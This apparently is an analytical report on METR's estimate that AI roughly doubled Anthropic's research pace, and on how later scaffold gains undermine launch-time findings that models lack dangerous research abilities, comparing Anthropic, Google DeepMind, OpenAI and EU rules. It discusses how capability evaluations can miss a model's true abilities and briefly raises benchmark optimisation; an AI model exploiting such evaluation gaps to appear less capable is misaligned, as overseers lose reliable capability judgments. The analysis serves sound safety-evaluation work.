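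Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the interval because METR was also unsure how well the index represents progress. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. Thezvi notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

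Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at about 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year. If its best released model gained 14 points in 10 months, the new pace is 16.8 points a year, or about 1.7 times the old one. If an unreleased model then brings the gain to 19 points in 12 months, the pace is 1.9 times the old one, even though nobody has retested any model and the earlier scores haven't changed.

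The two estimates are also statistically compatible, since 1.7 lies well inside METR's interval. Later in November, Anthropic itself calculated 1.88 for Claude Mythos 5.2.

Adding the newer models makes it harder to argue that the acceleration was a single jump. Thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could believe Anthropic made one big advance with its first Mythos model and then returned to its old pace. The unreleased models fit that account less well.

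The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the code names of three Anthropic models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. A company can use such models for months before the public sees them, so even a system card that describes the released model correctly gives an outdated picture of research inside the company.

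### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's faster pace. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but described this share as very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

One likely cause is a change in how developers train models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress across the industry and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models. People could have invented such models without help from AI, so some of Anthropic's speed-up may come from a better training method that its competitors also use.

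The share matters because Anthropic's threshold compares the pace of progress with what the company would otherwise expect, as well as with its past pace. If 80% of the increase above the old pace came from AI, we can estimate how fast Anthropic would have moved without it. At METR's central estimate, the increase is 0.9, and the other causes account for a fifth of that, or 0.18. Progress without AI would then have been 1.18 times as fast as before, and AI raised it from 1.18 to 1.9:

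| Acceleration on the index | Pace without AI's help | Speed-up from AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (low end of the interval) | 1.10 | 1.4x |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.18 | 1.6x |
| 2.8 (high end) | 1.36 | 2.1x |

By this calculation, AI alone had probably not doubled the pace, although it could have. The result depends heavily on the 80% figure, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for it. If AI caused all of the acceleration, the last column would match the first.

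Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and they told METR that it was not yet making most of its contributions independently. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon become more important. It found no clear bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

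### Why staff report much larger gains

In informal Slack polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, a far higher number than METR's estimate. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a more productive employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

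Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had already questioned an earlier estimate of 4x in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If the estimate were literally true, Anthropic would gain as much from AI as it would if all its technical employees did four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

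The amount of code is a more objective measure, but it also has problems. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. But Kwa calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the researchers' total output must have more than doubled. Others at METR disagreed. AI models can write long-winded code, in which case the number of lines would exaggerate the work done.

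| Measure at Anthropic | Reported increase |
|---|---|
| Self-reported productivity, heaviest users of Claude Opus 4.5 | 2x (median) |
| Self-reported productivity, Claude Mythos 5 | About 6x |
| Self-reported productivity, best internal model in October 2026 | About 12x |
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8x |
| A researcher's total output, in Kwa's estimate | More than 2x |
| Pace of improvement on the index since October 2025 | 1.9x |

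Only the last row measures the pace at which models improve, which is what the threshold concerns.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but presented the assessment as her colleagues' work, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, based on her reading of the report and the company's policy. METR's conclusions resemble the policy's conditions. It found that the pace had roughly doubled, that most of the increase probably came from AI, and that nothing obvious would prevent further increases.

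Cotra's conclusion is reasonable, but the published evidence doesn't establish it, because whether the resemblance is close enough depends on details that METR could not settle. The central estimate on the index was just below two, and the interval includes values both above and below two. METR's conclusion also covers only "well-specified" tasks (those with clear goals), while Anthropic's policy refers to AI's capabilities as a whole. If the pace without AI's help also rose, the acceleration relative to that pace was smaller.

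McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he did not dispute the main findings. He said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it was hard to say by how much. He also emphasised METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood relative to the policy.

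FutureSearch dates Anthropic's declaration that it had met the threshold to five days after METR's report. The declaration brought the company close to Cotra's view, although it still held that no released model had crossed the threshold.

Thezvi objected that, after METR's report, Anthropic could not confidently deny that Mythos 5.2 reached a doubling. However, METR's estimate of 1.9 is for a company using Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. METR had also received an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Thezvi considers the models close enough in ability for the objection to hold anyway. If so, Anthropic was too confident, but an estimate for a slightly stronger model can't prove that Mythos 5.2 reached a doubling.

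### Could the index exaggerate real progress?

Some critics doubt that a benchmark index can measure the pace of AI progress at all. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can grade, and developers can train models on similar tasks. A company might then progress much faster on its index than on research with vague goals and no automatic score.

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, *Over eight months of progress in two* raised the possibility that the company was optimising its models for its internal benchmarks. It also shows how dramatic the index can look when converted into other units. The rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview corresponded to 2.86 doublings in the length of task that a model completes half the time. Starting from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, that gives

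12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours,

or more than two working weeks. This is an extrapolation from the index, so any exaggeration in the index would carry over and grow with each doubling.

METR acknowledged that its estimate might be too high because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check. The years 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. But the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

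These criticisms weaken the claim that Anthropic had definitely crossed its threshold. They weaken Anthropic's denials just as much, because it used the same index to argue that Opus 5 had not caused a dramatic acceleration. If the index measures AI progress poorly, it is weak evidence both for and against a doubling.

### Does under-elicitation explain the disagreement?

Under-elicitation explains little of the disagreement over Anthropic's threshold. METR used Anthropic's own scores and internal data about the company's research. It did not give a released model a better scaffold and find that the model could do more than Anthropic had reported. Anthropic and METR then arrived at similar numbers, and the remaining dispute is about newer models, the causes of the acceleration and the meaning of the policy.

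Elicitation could still affect the 1.9x figure, because under-eliciting an older model can make later progress look faster than it was. If Anthropic had understated every model's ability by the same number of points, the pace would not change. But suppose its models' measured gains were 20 points in the two years before October 2025 and 19 in the year after, so that the pace rose from 10 points a year to 19. If weak scaffolds had hidden 4 points of ability in October 2025, but none at the start or end of the three years, the true gains would be 24 points and then 15, and the pace would have risen only 1.25 times. There is no evidence that this happened at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check without the underlying scores.

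Elicitation also matters when measuring how much a model helps the company that built it. Anthropic's staff can run many agents at once, with tools built for their own work. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, guessed that AI companies use about 10,000 times as much computing power on their models as ordinary users do. That figure is very rough, but if it is anywhere near right, an outsider's test with a normal budget would miss much of what a model contributes inside the company. METR avoided this problem by looking at the company's progress directly.

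Possible under-elicitation was a central concern for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had asked its staff to predict the effect of better scaffolds and METR did not trust their predictions. METR's own tests of the model still supported the "no".

### Has any developer revised an earlier finding?

No developer appears to have formally withdrawn a model's launch-time negative finding about automated AI research. METR did not ask OpenAI to revise its finding for GPT-5. After the May review, METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the missing survey answer. That correction would change the evidence in the February report but not its conclusion.

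Anthropic's November determination comes closest to a reversal. In August the company had not believed that AI was doubling the speed of its research, and by November 10 it had declared the threshold met. Both statements could have been right, because they describe the company at different times and the later one also depends on expected models. METR's view that the August report understated the acceleration gives some reason to doubt the earlier statement, but the redactions prevent outsiders from finding out how wrong it was, if at all.

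Anthropic has also begun to slow some of its work without reclassifying a released model. In an essay on November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor without humans but might soon be able to. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. When a newly trained model advances the frontier, the company also now waits 14 days before using it to work on future models, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

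## How much should a later gain lower confidence in a "no" given at launch?

A rerun can reach the same negative finding as the launch test and still give reason to be less confident in it. How much less depends on how far the launch score was below the threshold and how much of the model's ability the launch test missed.

### The margin and the gap

Suppose for now that a threshold corresponds to some benchmark score, T. With S again as the measured score and C as the best score the model could reach,

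margin = T − S, and gap = C − S.

A "no" given at launch is wrong if the gap between the model's true capability (C) and its launch score (S) is at least as large as the margin by which S fell short of the threshold. Nobody knows C, but if a sound rerun gives a score of R, the gap must be at least R − S.

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing gaps, because a score can't rise past 100%. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 35.6 points on CORE-Bench with a better scaffold, but a model that starts at 80% can't gain that much, however much its first test understated its ability. Ratios have the same problem. Opus 4.5's score rose to 1.84 times its original value, and a model that starts at 60% would have to reach 110% to match that.

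Odds avoid this problem. For a score p, written as a fraction,

odds = p / (1 − p).

A score of 20% has odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, a score of 50% has odds of 1, and a score of 90% has odds of 9. Odds have no upper limit. The margin is then the factor by which the odds must grow to reach the threshold, and the gap is the factor by which better elicitation could increase them.

There is also some evidence that odds are a natural scale for ability. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from general measures of a model's ability, they assumed an S-shaped curve:

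score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b)),

where x is the ability measure and a and b are constants fitted to each benchmark. On this curve, a fixed increase in x always multiplies the odds by the same factor, wherever the model starts. For 38 language models, the curve predicted scores with a typical error of 7 to 8 percentage points. A better scaffold isn't the same thing as a more able model, though, so this doesn't show that a scaffold will multiply every model's odds equally.

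### A worked example

Three same-model comparisons, from Kaggle competitions and the reproduction of research papers, show how large the gap can be:

| Model and benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, MLE-bench | 17.1% | 22.4% | 1.4 |
| o1, PaperBench | 13.2% | 24.4% | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench, original grading | 42.2% | 77.8% | 4.8 |

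The next table uses a hypothetical benchmark on which a score of 50% would mean that a model had reached the threshold. For several launch scores, it shows the margin and the score the model would reach if better elicitation multiplied its odds by each of the three factors.

| Launch score | Factor needed to reach 50% | With 1.4 | With 2.1 | With 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 7% | 10% | 20% |
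| 10% | 9 | 13% | 19% | 35% |
| 20% | 4 | 26% | 34% | 55% |
| 30% | 2.3 | 38% | 47% | 67% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 48% | 58% | 76% |

A "no" based on a launch score of 40% would be overturned by two of the three factors and would survive the third by less than two points. A gap as large as Opus 4.5's would also raise a launch score of 20% above the threshold. A launch score of 5% would have to rise 19-fold to reach it, and none of the three factors is close to that.

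A rerun that falls short of the threshold should still lower a reader's confidence in the "no" somewhat, because it rules out the smallest gaps. Suppose a model scored 20% at launch, and a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the gap in odds is below a factor of 2, a 30% chance that it is between 2 and 4, and a 10% chance that it is 4 or more. Only a gap of 4 or more would reach the threshold, so the reader is 90% confident in the "no". If a rerun then multiplies the odds by 2.1, it rules out gaps below 2. The other two possibilities remain in a ratio of 30 to 10, so confidence falls to 75%.

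If the same model had scored 5% at launch, the reader might have put the chance of a gap of 19 or more at only 1%. The same rerun would then lower confidence in the "no" from 99% to 97.5%. These figures slightly overstate the fall, because a model with a very large gap would often have gained more than 2.1 times in the rerun.

### Why three cases give no probability

One of the three factors is above 4, but that doesn't mean a launch score of 20% has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. These cases are well known because the score went up. They also involve different models, tasks and scaffolds, and other same-model comparisons give very different factors:

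| Model and benchmark | What changed | Scores | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, CORE-Bench | CORE-Agent to Claude Code | 51.1% to 42.2% | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, PaperBench | BasicAgent to IterativeAgent | 21.0% to 16.1% | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | Simple scaffold to best public one | 33% to 62.2% | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.2, the Apple and EPFL Kaggle study | ScienceFlow to Malena | 24.4% to 62.5% | 5.2 |
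| GPT-4o, MLE-bench | MLAB to AIDE | 0.8% to 8.7% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3, KernelBench Level 2 | One attempt to best of 100 | 4% to 37% | 14 |

A factor of 19 is therefore more plausible than the first three cases suggest. The largest factors come from the lowest scores, partly because a small change in a low score can multiply the odds several times. On a test with 45 tasks, an agent that passes two tasks instead of one slightly more than doubles its odds, and the extra pass could easily be luck.

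Even the same change of scaffold on CORE-Bench gave a factor of 4.8 for Opus 4.5 but 0.7 for Opus 4.1, so a developer can't measure the gap once with an old model and assume that it applies to the next.

The size of a known gap also depends on how hard people have tried to find it. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast what AI agents would score by January 2026, both with little elicitation and with the best available. For the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts were 54% and 87%, a factor of 5.7 in odds. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, they were 55% and 66%, a factor of 1.6. The researchers thought the Cybench gap was smaller probably because people had put far less effort into getting good results on it. They found no public results with strong elicitation for RE-Bench, the only one of their three agent benchmarks that tests machine learning research,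 so they could not estimate a gap there.

To estimate the probability of a large later gain, researchers would have to choose the models and benchmarks before seeing any results, rerun every test after a fixed time with the best scaffold available, and publish all the outcomes. If the odds rose at least fourfold in 2 of 20 such reruns, a developer could start by assuming a roughly 10% chance of a gain that large.

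GPT-5's Kaggle result comes closest to testing a finding made at launch. Going from OpenAI's 9% to the 29% estimated for R&D-Agent on nearly the same competitions would multiply the odds by about 4.

### The case against relying on cheap tests

A developer has limited time to test a model before release. Afterwards, anyone with access can try to get better performance from it, and a claim about what the model can't do has to hold for the most successful of these users.

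METR's work on GPU kernels shows that a cheap test may reveal little. METR found that performance rose with the number of attempts along a smooth power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplied the result by the same amount. The curve was still rising at the largest budget, so the data gave no sign of where C might be. METR's agents spent about 1/100,000 of what METR thinks leading developers spend optimising one model design.

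METR concluded that elicitation effort should match the economic value a model could provide. This is a demanding standard for AI research, because a developer whose model could do a researcher's job would be willing to spend thousands of dollars on a single project. A test that allows a few dollars per task therefore gives little evidence of how the company would use the model.

This argument is convincing against tests that stop while scores are still rising, but it doesn't rule out upper bounds. A test like METR's $10,000 speedrun runs, continued until the agent has nothing useful left to try, can support a "no" for that task and scaffold, though it costs much more than most launch tests.

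### The case that the thresholds are much further away

Developers' thresholds concern replacing researchers or speeding up a whole company's work, and none of the benchmarks tests anything close to that. An agent can get much better at tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading without being able to run a research project.

Opus 4.5 scored 95% on CORE-Bench with corrected grading, but METR still judged the risk from automated research to be very low for both that model and the newer Opus 4.6. If a model can score 95% and remain below the threshold, a rise from 42% to 78% is no reason to think a model has crossed it.

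But a developer that accepts this argument can't also treat a low score as strong evidence unless it can explain why a model above the threshold would have scored higher. Often there is a good explanation. For example, a model able to replace a research engineer should be able to get someone else's code running, so failing CORE-Bench should count as evidence that it is below the threshold. This reasoning holds only if the scaffold gave the model a fair chance, and a successful rerun casts doubt on that.

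### What divides the two sides

Both sides can accept every measured gain and still disagree about the "no", because they differ on how benchmark scores relate to thresholds. An example with invented numbers shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose a developer is 80% confident, before any benchmark test, that its model is below the threshold, based on other evidence such as staff experience. That is odds of 4 to 1. The model then scores low on the launch test. The developer believes a model below the threshold would almost always score this low, and a model above it would do so only 5% of the time. The low score therefore multiplies the odds by 20, to 80 to 1, and raises the developer's confidence to 99%.

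Later, someone reruns the test with a better scaffold and the model gets a high score. The low score now tells the developer nothing, because the weak scaffold explains it. What remains is the original 80% and the new high score. Assume that any model above the threshold would get such a score with the better scaffold. The developer's confidence then depends on how many models below the threshold would get it too:

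| Share of below-threshold models that would also score high | Confidence in the "no" after the rerun |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 10% | 29% |

People who think the thresholds are far from these benchmarks put the share close to 100%. For them, the rerun removes the launch test's support for the "no" but adds no evidence that the model is dangerous. Others think a high score comes close to the threshold, so they put the share much lower, and for them the rerun makes a "no" unlikely to be true.

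For today's benchmarks and for thresholds about replacing whole research teams, the larger share is more plausible, since several models have done very well on such tests while remaining below the threshold. After a large gain, a reader should then return to the confidence that the other evidence supports. For GPT-5, that evidence includes poor results on OpenAI's internal research problems and METR's failure to get any lasting speedrun improvement from it, so the "no" is still likely to be right.

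Thresholds about acceleration are a harder case, because a model can speed up research without replacing anyone. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". If so, a better scaffold can itself bring a company closer to the threshold, as well as show that an earlier test was weak. OpenAI's High level, which requires only the effect of a good assistant, is also closer to what these benchmarks measure than Anthropic's test of replacing its whole research staff.

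### Anthropic: regular reports without a fixed margin

Anthropic's policy once included a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under that policy, it found that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

The edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied when Opus 4.5 came out allowed the company to release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, without giving a number for that distance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the policy also required Anthropic to repeat its full set of tests after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of fine-tuning. The interval was originally three months, but Anthropic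 found that this made teams put frequent testing ahead of good testing. One round of tests ran three days late because staff were still improving their elicitation.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaces those triggers with a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model the company offers to the public, so an old "no" comes up for review even if the model hasn't changed. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any it has already analysed. Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, but the policy sets no margin and doesn't specify how hard testers must try to get the best performance from a model.

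Opus 4.5's low CORE-Bench score came from the team at Princeton, so no rule about Anthropic's own tests would have prevented it. The higher score appeared within days, long before a report was due. Under the current policy, Anthropic could have taken it into account in the next report but wouldn't have been required to. The policy lists what each report must say about past decisions, including changes in safeguards and missed safety goals, but the list doesn't include whether earlier capability findings were correct.

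The rule on outside review has a similar weakness. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be past the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. If poor elicitation led to a mistaken "no", Anthropic would not have to get a review that might have exposed the mistake. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can ask for a review anyway, and Anthropic has let METR review reports when the policy did not require it.

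### Google DeepMind: an early warning that moves

Google DeepMind's framework, updated in April 2026, comes closest to the idea of a margin. For each critical threshold, the company sets a lower "alert threshold" to warn that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the two is a "safety buffer". Testers try to use suitable scaffolds and computing power so that they measure both the model on its own and the systems people are likely to build with it.

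The framework doesn't give the size of the buffer. If a model sets off an alert but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold. That is sensible if the test has become too easy, as many have. But a developer that underestimates the model's abilities could use the rule to dismiss a correct warning.

Retesting depends mainly on changes to the model. A new version needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new abilities or performs much better, and if the improvement could undermine the reasons for considering the model safe. In all three cases in the worked example, the scaffold improved but the model stayed the same, so this rule would not have required a retest. The company also says it considers outside evaluations and monitors models after release, so it could notice such gains, but it has no fixed duty to act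 on them.

Google DeepMind argues that it needs to allow less for outside effort when assessing AI research than when assessing other risks. A criminal group might work much harder than the company's testers to get dangerous biological advice from a model. But the company doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than it does, so it can look at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

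Evidence from a company's own staff is a good reply to the charge that launch tests put too little effort into elicitation, because daily use by a large research staff is extensive elicitation. But it would not have helped with the test scores. Small outside teams got far more Kaggle medals from GPT-5 than OpenAI reported, even though OpenAI had more money and knew the model better. Staff evidence also arrives late, because people have to build new tools before anyone can see their effect. For example, the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve used to speed up Google's kernels already existed when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve.

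### OpenAI: how certain must a "no" be?

OpenAI's rules give the least detail about how it tests. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework sets thresholds and responses but doesn't discuss the details of its capability evaluations. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, and confirmed that the Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its approach.

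OpenAI's own researchers found the PaperBench gain by trying a second scaffold, which shows that ordinary good practice can catch a large gap. It took outside researchers seven months to find the o1-preview gain, but that gain was small enough to matter only for a model very close to the threshold. GPT-5's gap was larger, but OpenAI did not discuss outside results when it ruled out High for GPT-5.2.

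OpenAI has handled uncertainty differently in other areas. In 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity, one level above its rating for earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that acts when it "cannot rule out" an ability has to take every loss of confidence seriously, while one that acts only after showing that the ability exists can ignore most reruns.

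How confident a developer should be in a "no" depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong "no" would do 20 times as much harm as unnecessary safeguards, the developer should adopt the safeguards once the chance of being wrong passes 5%. In the earlier example, the rerun that lowered confidence from 90% to 75% would not change the decision, because safeguards were already warranted at 90%. A fall from 99% to 97.5% would not change it either, because the chance of being wrong would still be below 5%. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For harm that severe, the ratio could be far higher than 20, and even 97.5% confidence might not be enough.

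### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Of these sets of rules, only the Code names under-elicitation as a reason for a safety margin. According to the text reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), the margin must allow for later improvements in a model's abilities, for under-elicitation and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The Code leaves the size of the margin to the developer.

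Developers must also use state-of-the-art elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and extra computing power among the methods the Code covers, and notes that the tests must match how people are expected to use the model. For Opus 4.5, that would include Claude Code, the scaffold that produced the higher CORE-Bench score. Under the same duty, OpenAI should have tested GPT-5 with a Kaggle scaffold at least as good as R&D-Agent, although R&D-Agent's own result with GPT-5 appeared only after launch.

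The Code requires a developer to give the EU's AI Office a new report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. The developer must also update a report whenever it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained new tools or testing methods have improved a lot.

The six-month rule would have missed most of the cases. OpenAI had replaced o1-preview with stronger models before R&D-Agent's result appeared in May 2025, and it replaced GPT-5 within about four months. When developers release new models this quickly, few stay among the most capable long enough to need a scheduled update. The other rule has no such limit, and a much better scaffold seems to be the sort of development it describes. But the developer decides whether its case has been seriously weakened, and a developer that thinks benchmarks are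 far from the threshold will usually decide that it hasn't.

Timing also limits the Code's effect. The rules apply to models released from August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. Older models such as o1 have until August 2027 to comply. GPT-5 came out five days after the rules took effect, and Opus 4.5 three months later, so the rules covered both models when the higher scores appeared, but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

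Outsiders may never learn how large a margin a developer has used, because the full reports go to the AI Office and the public gets a summary at most. But the Code requires developers to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' results for more than 30 working days. The Code also suggests public leaderboards for monitoring models after release.

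A developer could combine these rules with the clause on historical accuracy to set a margin based on past reruns. It could calculate how much later tests had multiplied the odds for its earlier models, and require the next launch score to be low enough that the largest of those increases would not push it past the mark. With a mark of 50% and a past factor of 4.8, the limit would be a score of about 17%. If the developer also counted DeepSeek-V3's factor of 14, the limit would be below 7%.
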